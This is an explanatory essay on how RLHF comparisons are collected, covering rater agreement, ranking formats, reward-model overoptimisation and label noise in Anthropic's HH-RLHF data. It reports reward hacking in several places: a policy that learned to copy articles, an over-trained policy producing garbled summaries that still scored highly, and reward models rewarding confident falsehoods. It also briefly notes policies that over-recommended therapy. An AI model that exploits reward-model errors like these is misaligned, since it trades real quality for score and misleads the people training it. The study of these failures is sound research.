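
For most queries, the two explanations predict the same choices. A careful rater who finds that a copied summary is accurate chooses it, and so does a rater who only checks for copying. The explanations differ when an accurate summary uses new words, as the human-written ones usually did, and in those cases the raters' choices fit the shortcut. The instructions for news may have encouraged the shortcut, because they listed quotations that don't appear verbatim in the article as a fault, which gave raters a reason to look for exact matches. The four-way format may also have made the shortcut more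 tempting, since a careful rater had to check four summaries against the text. The team did not collect pairwise comparisons for training, so we can't tell whether the format had this effect.

More picks would not have solved the problem. If many raters take the same shortcut, their errors don't cancel out, and the reward model learns the shortcut as if it were the preference. The final vote could not expose the problem either, because raters from the same company judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the rating process.

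The team also tuned a model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. It copied only 6% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 30% for news. But 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate, and raters preferred the copying model in 80% and 74% of cases, respectively. The inaccuracies gave raters a good reason for that preference, however they judged the summaries.

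Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data, particularly the speed of collection. Raters had to judge new responses within about 30 minutes during training, which left little time to check their answers, and the team often discovered a drop in quality only after the run was over. Judging new responses still seemed to help, as the resulting summaries won about 64% of the time against those of a model trained only on judgments of GPT-2's original output. The team recommended a compromise in which raters judge a large batch, collection pauses while the model trains, and raters then judge a new batch from the improved model. All these comparisons rest on single training runs, and some results look like noise. On Reddit posts, for example, the model trained on 60,000 picks beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

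### Turning a ranking into pairs

A 2020 study of summaries went back to pairwise comparisons, but OpenAI's next large project had raters rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The raters were about 40 contractors hired on the basis of a screening test.

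A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because it places every response above or below every other. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts, so one ranking per prompt would give about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The team trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset, as if each came from a separate query, made the reward model overfit in a single pass. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass can use the same response for eight updates. This reward model tended to overfit when it went through the data more than once, and the repeats within a single pass had the same effect.

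The solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and average their losses. Suppose the reward model gives four responses equal scores, and the rater ranks them A, B, C, D. Each pair pushes the winner's score up by 0.5 and the loser's down by 0.5. The table shows the total push on each response.

| Response | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Total push | Average over six pairs |
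|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.08 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| D | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

When the pairs from a ranking are grouped, the network changes once, to better match the whole ranking. With shuffled pairs, B's score would move at three points in training, up twice and down once, and each time the network could fit that text a little more closely. Grouping also saves computation, because the network processes each of the nine responses only once instead of repeating the work for 36 pairs. With grouping, the overfitting disappeared and the reward model predicted unseen choices much better.

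Lambert notes that the averaging also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the training. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results are evidence for the whole procedure, which also included training on responses people had written. They don't show whether rankings worked better than pairs or single picks would have.

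### Would other raters have chosen the same?

The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and did not use their answers for training. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

The figures presumably refer to pairs, for which guessing gives 50% agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2019 figures. One way to compare them is to measure how far agreement rises from the level of guessing towards 100%. By this measure, the InstructGPT team's hired raters got 45% of the way, almost as far as the 2019 researchers did when judging sentiment (49%) and much further than those researchers' hired raters (17%). Different texts may explain part of the gap between the two groups of hired raters, but the InstructGPT team also gave its raters detailed instructions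 and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

The team tested whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular people by splitting the raters into five groups, training a reward model on four of them and testing it on the fifth. It predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for raters in its training set. Most of what it learned therefore carried over to new raters, at least when the same team had selected and instructed them.

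It is hard to know how good the reward model's 72% accuracy is, because no model can always predict the choices of raters who disagree with each other. If raters are interchangeable and every pair is equally difficult, 72.6% agreement means that each rater sides with the majority about 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would be right equally often. But if raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the others, the same agreement rate limits a perfect reward model to about 73%. The average agreement rate can't distinguish these cases, so InstructGPT's reward model might have been almost perfect or might have had considerable room to improve.

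### Information, reading and mistakes

Information theory gives a rough way to compare the three formats. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pairwise comparison therefore gives at most 1 bit, and a pick from four gives at most 2. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of four gives at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. A ranking of nine gives at most about 18.5 bits.

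The number of pairs in a ranking overstates how much information it contains. A ranking of nine texts contains 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information, because many of the pairs follow from the others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C.

The information gained from a person's choice or ranking has to be weighed against how much text they must read to make it. The next table compares two invented but realistic cases: a 500-token article with 75-token summaries, and a 20-token question to a chatbot with 400-token answers.

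| Format | Article: tokens read | Bits per 1,000 tokens | Question: tokens read | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 650 | 1.5 | 820 | 1.2 |
| Pick from four | 800 | 2.5 | 1,620 | 1.2 |
| Ranking of four | 800 | 5.7 | 1,620 | 2.8 |

Ziegler and colleagues' reason for using four options applies to the article, where most of the reading is in the prompt. It doesn't apply to the chatbot, where picking the best of four gives twice as much information as choosing between two but also takes twice as much reading. Ranking is more efficient in both cases because it uses more of what the rater has already read.

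A ranking saves reading but does not save much judging. A rater who builds one by comparing two responses at a time may need five comparisons to order four responses and at least 19 to order nine, while picking the best of four takes only three. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise notes that a ranking provides more information but places a greater burden on the rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that each pairwise comparison conveys little information.

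When responses are long, raters seem to spend most of their time reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured how long people took to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult request. Choosing alone took 419 seconds, about a hundred times as long as a typical comparison of robot clips. When raters also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the task took 455 seconds, only 9% more, so it makes sense to ask for more than a choice once someone has read both texts carefully. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each original and its rewrite formed a new pair, which gave about ten pairs per task instead of one.

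Mistakes reduce all these figures. Suppose again, for simplicity, that a rater picks the best of four with probability q and otherwise picks at random from the rest, and also that each response is equally likely to be the best. Hired raters agreed 38% of the time, so a pick by one of them carries about 0.3 bits instead of 2. A pick by one of the authors, who agreed 62% of the time, carries about 0.9. A pairwise comparison with InstructGPT's agreement rate carries about 0.36 bits, slightly more than a hired rater's pick from four. The tasks and the people were different, so this doesn't show that pairs are the better format. But better raters nearly tripled the information in a pick, while moving from pairs to picks from four can at most double the information per judgment.

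A ranking also forces the rater to order responses that are almost equally good. In a ranking of nine, the fifth and sixth responses may well be in that order by chance, yet that pair counts as much in training as the first and ninth.

### Recent theory on picks and rankings

Splitting a ranking into pairs is convenient but misdescribes the data. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Luce's formula to whole rankings, treats a ranking as a series of picks, each choosing the best of the responses that remain. In the egg example, with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the chance of the ranking B, A, C is the chance of picking B from all three (31%) times the chance of picking A over C (73%), or about 22%. Multiplying the chances of the three separate pairs gives 17%. The results differ because independent pairs can form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible in a ranking.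 With these scores, that would happen about 21% of the time. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of robot learning, likewise notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that both methods approach the true scores as the data grow, provided that people follow the Plackett–Luce model and the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Fitting the whole ranking is more efficient because its estimates vary less when there is a lot of data. InstructGPT's method therefore wasted some information but did not lead to the wrong scores.

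A larger difference separates rankings from single picks. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, asked how many queries a learner needs to put a fixed set of items in the right order, ignoring mistakes between items whose true values differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Their assumptions about noise cover both Thurstone's bell curve and Luce's formula. In the hardest cases, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows as follows:

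full rankings: V / ε²

single picks: V / (P × ε²)

Here V is an upper limit on the variance of the noise, ε is the tolerance, and P is the chance that the least popular item wins. P appears because a pick gives no information about the order of two losers, so the learner has to wait until each of them wins sometimes. If four responses have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, Luce's formula gives the last one a 3% chance of winning, so single picks could need about 30 times as many queries as rankings.

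This need for more data matters only to someone who must rank the worst responses correctly. Alovisetti and colleagues explain that earlier work claimed single picks needed much less data because its measure of error gave little weight to mistakes among unpopular items. A developer who uses the reward model to choose the best of many responses can tolerate those mistakes too. The theory also assumes that people answer about the same set repeatedly, whereas raters usually see a set of responses once, so a reward model has to learn about poor responses from other prompts with similar text.

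Theory has been slower to show that larger sets help at all. According to Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, earlier guarantees for learning from rankings did not improve as the rankings got longer, and some got worse, even though longer rankings contain more information. Their own algorithm shows people the set of options about which it is most uncertain on average. For sets of constant size K and a number of queries T, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

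d / √(T × K)

where d is the number of features. Going from two options to eight thus allows a quarter as many queries for the same guarantee. The product of T and K, which is the total number of responses that raters read, stays the same. The guaranteed saving is therefore in the reading of prompts, as in Ziegler and colleagues' original argument. Their lower bound shrinks in proportion to K, not to its square root, which leaves open the possibility of a larger saving.

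*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) addresses which sets to show when there are too many to ask about them all. Its method selects the most informative sets in advance, and in its experiments larger sets reduced the number of queries needed.

All of these guarantees depend on the Plackett–Luce model or something close to it, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows how that assumption can mislead. Under the model, a learner could ask a rater to rank four copies of response A and four copies of response B, then extract four independent comparisons of A with B. A real rater would notice the copies and decide between A and B only once. Responses from the same policy are rarely exact copies, but they often share an argument or a mistake, so a rater's judgments of them are not independent either. When raters' tastes differ, the choice of format can even change which response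 is ranked best overall.

Machine judges avoid some of the difficulties people have with ranking. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) had a language model order 15 items, either all at once or by comparing all 105 pairs. The two orders matched a reference ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.85, but ranking all at once took 98 seconds and comparing pairs took 2,545. The test used one small set of engineering problems. A person asked to rank 15 long answers would have to remember the first while reading the last, and InstructGPT's raters never ranked more than nine.

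## Comparing summaries, and the cost of maximising the score

OpenAI's 2019 summarization models learned to copy because raters rewarded copying, and the team blamed the way it had collected the judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, changed almost all of that process in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They went back to pairwise comparisons. They also trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening of a news article makes a summary that is hard to beat.

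### Training and monitoring the raters

The raters came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labeling companies. The researchers first compared summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and wrote instructions. New raters then did paid training on a shared set of summaries, where they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed those who performed worst. Raters were paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, so they had less reason to hurry.

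Before comparing two summaries, a rater read them without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This revealed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. It presumably also made it harder to judge a summary just by looking for copied sentences.

Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team compare raters and show them where they disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, in office hours or on video calls. Most batches included some comparisons of human-written summaries with those of a model trained to imitate them. The team used the win rate in these comparisons to check whether the raters' standards were drifting, and it stayed roughly constant over time. The team also alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining its models, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.

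On one set of pairs, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, give or take 2 points, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4. These figures leave out pairs on which either person was indifferent. We can compare them roughly with 2019 by again measuring how far agreement rises from guessing towards 100%. On Reddit summaries, agreement between raters and researchers covered 17% of that distance in 2019 and 54% in 2020. Agreement among the researchers hardly changed on this measure (48% and 46%), so the task was probably about as hard as before and the raters had become much better at judging what the researchers wanted.

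Across the training set, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 95% after discussing the pairs with each other, which suggests that many disagreements came from overlooked details rather than taste. A majority vote of three raters matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater, but the team usually asked only one person about each pair so that it could cover more pairs. Low-confidence answers were less useful than the others, but keeping them was still better than dropping them.

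### Better summaries, and a second look at the news

The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that correcting for length lowers the win rates by about 5 percentage points, which leaves their 6.7-billion-parameter policy at about 65%.

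The larger policy did not learn to copy. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the imitation model of the same size.

In a separate test on news articles, the raters again preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. This time the researchers examined the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which raters had most strongly favoured the opening sentences, and they mostly agreed with the raters. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were highlights that news sites wrote for people who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. Some of what looked like a shortcut in 2019 may therefore have been a fair judgement of poor summaries.

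### Training past the peak

The reward model was trained on a limited range of summaries, so the team tested how far they could optimise a policy for its score before the score became useless. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties, using an earlier reward model that had been trained on about three-quarters as much data. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

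At first, people liked the summaries more as training raised the score. With further training, their preference fell short of the reward model's predictions, then declined while the score kept rising. Eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

Among the policies whose summaries the paper prints, the most heavily trained had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model. In a 50-token summary, this means each token is typically about 150 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model. The final policies had divergences of 14 and 18, which give a factor of less than 1.5.

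In one human-written summary, a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. For the same post, the over-trained policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", added a string of question marks and complaints about harm to his fitness, and ended with a misspelled, profane plea for change. Its summaries of two other posts, one about a password left saved on a work computer and one about old scars, follow almost the same template, including the phrase "negatively effecting". The policy's summaries still give the rough gist of each post, and they probably exaggerate what a good summary of a request for advice contains, which is a person, a problem and a question.

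A score that isn't learned can fail this way too. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard formula that counts words shared with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### Why the top score is too high

A reward model's score is an estimate, so we can write it as the response's true quality plus an error. Even if the error averages zero over all the responses a model writes, the top-scoring response has a positive error on average, because a response can get the top score by being good, by having a large positive error, or both. With more candidates, there are more large errors.

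Suppose true quality and the error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The middle columns of the table show the average result of best-of-n sampling.

| Responses (n) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Score, with a rare flaw | True quality, with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
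| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | −3.0 |

The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a score of 4.6 but a true quality of only 2.3. Half of its score is error, because errors vary as much as quality does. True quality still rises as the number of candidates grows, so errors of this kind explain why quality improves less than the score, but not why it would fall.

True quality declines only if the reward model's errors get worse at high scores. In the last two columns, one response in 1,000 has a flaw that raters never rejected in the reward model's training data. The model gives such responses a score of 8, although their true quality is −3. The flaw almost never appears in a sample of 10, but it appears 63% of the time in a sample of 1,000, and a flawed response is then selected because it has the highest score.

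Reinforcement learning can find much rarer flaws than best-of-n sampling, which can only choose among responses the starting model wrote. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. If a slightly garbled plea scores well, the policy writes more of them, and some will be even more garbled. Repeated steps can lead to outputs like the gymnastics summary, which the starting model would hardly ever have written.

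### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring these curves precisely would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

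Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, with different values for each method, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The team chose the first formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

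Differentiating shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4. If β falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to a divergence of 20.

As reward models grew, β fell smoothly while α for reinforcement learning stayed nearly constant, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell, and it reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, but four times as much new data raised it substantially. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter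 one because it started with a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence of 10 doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, though, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

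The gold model is a weak substitute for a person. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 explained that a pothole is a structural weakness that lets water in, and it scored 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out a second source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what people want. The evidence that people's own preferences rise and fall comes from Stiennon and colleagues' raters.

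### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a divergence of K, the largest possible gain over the starting model grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in the paper's simplified theory they give no information about any others. The learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, as the middle columns of the table above show. Beyond a divergence of about log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation. Collecting ten times as much data raises this limit by only about 2.3 units.

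The theory needed testing because real reward models do learn about responses that nobody compared. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than it supports the square root. The pattern held, with a looser fit, when random noise changed a third of the labels. Again no people took part, and the team reweighted or selected existing responses without training a policy.

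### Testing the remedies

The KL penalty is still the usual defence, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a typical part of RLHF. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

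Aouad and colleagues tested the ideal form of the penalty by reweighting responses with the exponential formula for the best policy. The best gain grew with the data just as slowly as under best-of-n, so the penalty did not remove the limit. Quality also falls if the penalty is too weak. If it is too strong, the policy improves less than it could, as *PIRA* (2025) also notes. Stiennon and colleagues' good and bad policies all had a KL penalty, and the researchers needed human judgments to tell them apart. For direct preference optimisation, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) concludes that several common safeguards, including limits on how far the policy may move, can work in practice but cannot provably prevent over-optimisation.

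Ensembles are a direct way to reduce the errors. A developer trains several reward models and uses their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, three options that *UMM-RM* (2025) lists. In the bell-curve example, averaging four models with independent errors raises the true quality of the top-scoring response out of 1,000 from 2.3 to 2.9. If only one of the four overrates the rare flaw and the others correctly give it −3, a response with the flaw averages about −0.3 and is almost never chosen. Averaging doesn't help if all four models overrate the flaw.

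Reward models often share errors, because they learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same language model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that ensembles hold up better when their members start from separately pretrained language models than when they differ only in later tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate the problem, because their members all shared some faults. Subtracting a measure of uncertainty has a theoretical guarantee, but according to the paper on direct preference optimisation, the usual way to calculate that uncertainty is impractical for modern language models.

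The other remedy is to keep asking raters to compare the current policy's responses, as in the robot experiment. Stiennon and colleagues did this too. Their final reward model learned from more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by policies trained with the earlier reward model. They also improved their settings and cleaned the data between versions, so we can't tell how much the fresh comparisons contributed.

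Gao and colleagues calculated that if a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score would rise by β × d × log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 again, a policy that goes twice as far as the peak ends with a gold score of 0.83 if it covers that distance in one round and 2.72 if it takes two. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. The formula must also fail if the rounds become too short.

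Retraining is still used, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists it among the established remedies. The paper argues that most methods that work on the reward model still let the policy exploit its weaknesses. Fresh comparisons also can't correct the raters' own errors. In 2019, raters judged new summaries throughout training and kept choosing the copies.

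## Wrong and inconsistent labels in Anthropic's dialogue comparisons

For the 2020 summaries, OpenAI trained its raters, measured how often they agreed with the researchers and dismissed those who did worst. Anthropic, which develops Claude, did little of this when it collected comparisons for a general assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked one. Researchers now often use the published dataset, HH-RLHF, to study bad labels.

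### Two replies at every turn

A worker wrote a message to a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for any kind of help with text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which training treats as the worse one. The team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

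About 80% of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and most of the rest came from Upwork. Anthropic chose its regular workers by how well they wrote, guessing that people who hold interesting conversations are also good judges. It did not select them by how they chose between responses.

The replies came from three sources as the models improved. The last column shows how often the final reward model predicted the worker's choice on comparisons it wasn't trained on.

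| Source of the replies | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained on earlier comparisons, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Accuracy fell because better replies are harder to tell apart, but comparisons between them were still worth collecting. The team trained one policy on comparisons from the first source and another on an equal number from all three sources, and workers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three.

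A flaw in the harmlessness task was that workers always continued from the worse reply, so the data rarely showed a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The task also conflicts with the helpfulness task, because a refusal often wins on harmlessness but loses on helpfulness. A reward model trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other. Still, *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that training on both made the assistant significantly more harmless than training on the helpfulness data alone.

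### Agreement and calibration

Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the workers got 26% of the way from guessing to full agreement, while OpenAI's raters in 2020 got 54% of the way. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the workers more often than the researchers did.

If the researchers always knew the better reply and workers chose differently only through random slips, no model could predict the workers' choices better than the researchers did. That result therefore means that either the researchers made mistakes too, or the workers' errors followed a pattern that the model could learn.

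The reward model was also well calibrated, meaning that its score gaps matched how often workers chose the higher-scoring reply. The match was close for a model trained only on helpfulness. A model trained on both kinds of data was slightly under-confident, and calibration worsened at high scores. But good calibration doesn't show that workers choose well, because if a certain kind of mistake regularly misleads them, a well-calibrated model will predict the choices they make as a result.

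### Four causes of disagreement

A slip is a choice the rater would take back on a second look. Anthropic asked some workers to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and this combination confused them into making errors.

In a near-tie, the two replies are about equally good. For example, one user wanted help with a running routine, and the replies were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

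Some labels are wrong because the rater can't tell which reply is true, or doesn't check. Workers often preferred replies with broken web addresses, although Anthropic had instructed them that lying isn't helpful.

Even careful, informed people can disagree because their tastes differ. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that some people favour strict refusals, while others prefer a reply that redirects the user helpfully.

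A single recorded choice looks the same in all four cases. Asking again would help to separate them.

| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Other raters | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Mostly choose the other reply | Errors cancel out |
| Near-tie | Often changes the answer | Split about evenly | The model learns that the gap is small |
| Missing knowledge | Repeats the error | Often make the same error | The model becomes surer of the error |
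| Taste | Repeats the choice | Split, each consistently | The model measures the split but can't settle it |

More data therefore compensates for accidental mistakes, and labels on near-ties don't need fixing. Errors from missing knowledge require better-informed raters or more time to check. Differences in taste raise the separate question of whether one score can work for everyone.

### What random flips do to the scores

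Suppose every recorded choice has the same chance ε of being the reverse of the rater's real one, whatever the replies contain. If a share p of raters really prefer A to B, the share of recorded choices for A is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

With ε = 20% and p = 90%, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from log(90/10) ≈ 2.2 to log(74/26) ≈ 1.05. The 10% of random answers that the robot experiment allowed for is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

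| Real preference | Real gap | Recorded preference | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

As long as ε is below 50%, the majority of recorded choices still favors the reply that raters prefer, so with enough data, any two replies that raters compared directly stay in the right order. But the gaps shrink unevenly, which can change the order of replies that nobody compared. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, C beats D 90% of the time and D beats B 90% of the time. A should then be 4.6 above B, and C 4.4 above B. After the gaps shrink, A is 1.35 above B and C is 2.1 above B, so C ranks above A.

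Smaller gaps also weaken training with a KL penalty. With β = 0.5 and two replies that start out equally likely, shrinking the gap from 2.2 to 1.05 cuts the better reply's share from 99% to 89%.

Flips also make each comparison less informative. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive how much more data their correction for flips needs to reach the same guarantee. The number of comparisons grows by a factor of about

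1 / (1 − 2ε)²

which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at a rate of 40%. Random flips are expensive, but more data can pay for them.

### When errors depend on the content

Now suppose that raters go wrong mainly on confident falsehoods. When both replies sound hesitant, they pick the true one 80% of the time. When the true reply sounds hesitant and the false one confident, 60% pick the false one. Let the reward model be

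score = a × (true) + b × (confident)

The choices between hesitant replies give a = log(80/20), or 1.39. The other choices give a − b = log(40/60), or −0.41, so b is about 1.79. The model therefore gives confidence more weight than truth, although the raters wanted only truth. It also adds 1.79 to the score of every other confident reply, including answers to questions on which nobody was fooled.

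Random flips would not have this effect. If 20% of choices were flipped regardless of what the replies contained, and confidence made no difference to the raters, the true reply would be chosen 68% of the time in both kinds of pair. The fitted values would then be a = 0.75 and b = 0, so truth would count for less and confidence would not count at all. More data would bring b closer to zero in that case, but closer to 1.79 with the confident falsehoods.

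In one example, Anthropic's reward model strongly preferred a fluent but false explanation of how US presidential elections work to an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The false explanation claimed that the Electoral College has 270 electors and that 250 votes are enough to win, but the real numbers are 538 and 270. Bai and colleagues caution that people had written both replies, so the replies may have differed from anything in the model's training, and the example doesn't prove that workers trained the model to favor confidence. Larger policies trained on the data also improved on a test of truthfulness.

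Errors that workers share are also hard to detect from the data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two scores agreed at first but diverged as the policy exploited errors specific to the first model. But a mistake that workers make throughout the data appears in both halves, so both models would learn to reward it. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may share failures.

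### Repeated labels and filtering

One remedy is to ask more people about each pair. If three raters each choose wrongly 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Voting also helped with the 2020 summaries, but by less than this.

For the same money, labeling new pairs is usually better than collecting several labels per pair. By the rule above, 3,000 pairs with one label each are worth about 1,080 clean comparisons, while 1,000 pairs decided by a vote of three are worth about 630. Voting also amplifies errors that most raters share. If 60% of raters believe a false claim, the majority of three will believe it 65% of the time.

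In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for bad labels without collecting new human judgments. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' scores for each reply. In about 25% of the pairs, the rejected reply had the higher average score, even though the models had trained on the label. In one such pair, the chosen reply was apparently "That's a tough one" and the rejected reply was a paragraph of study tips.

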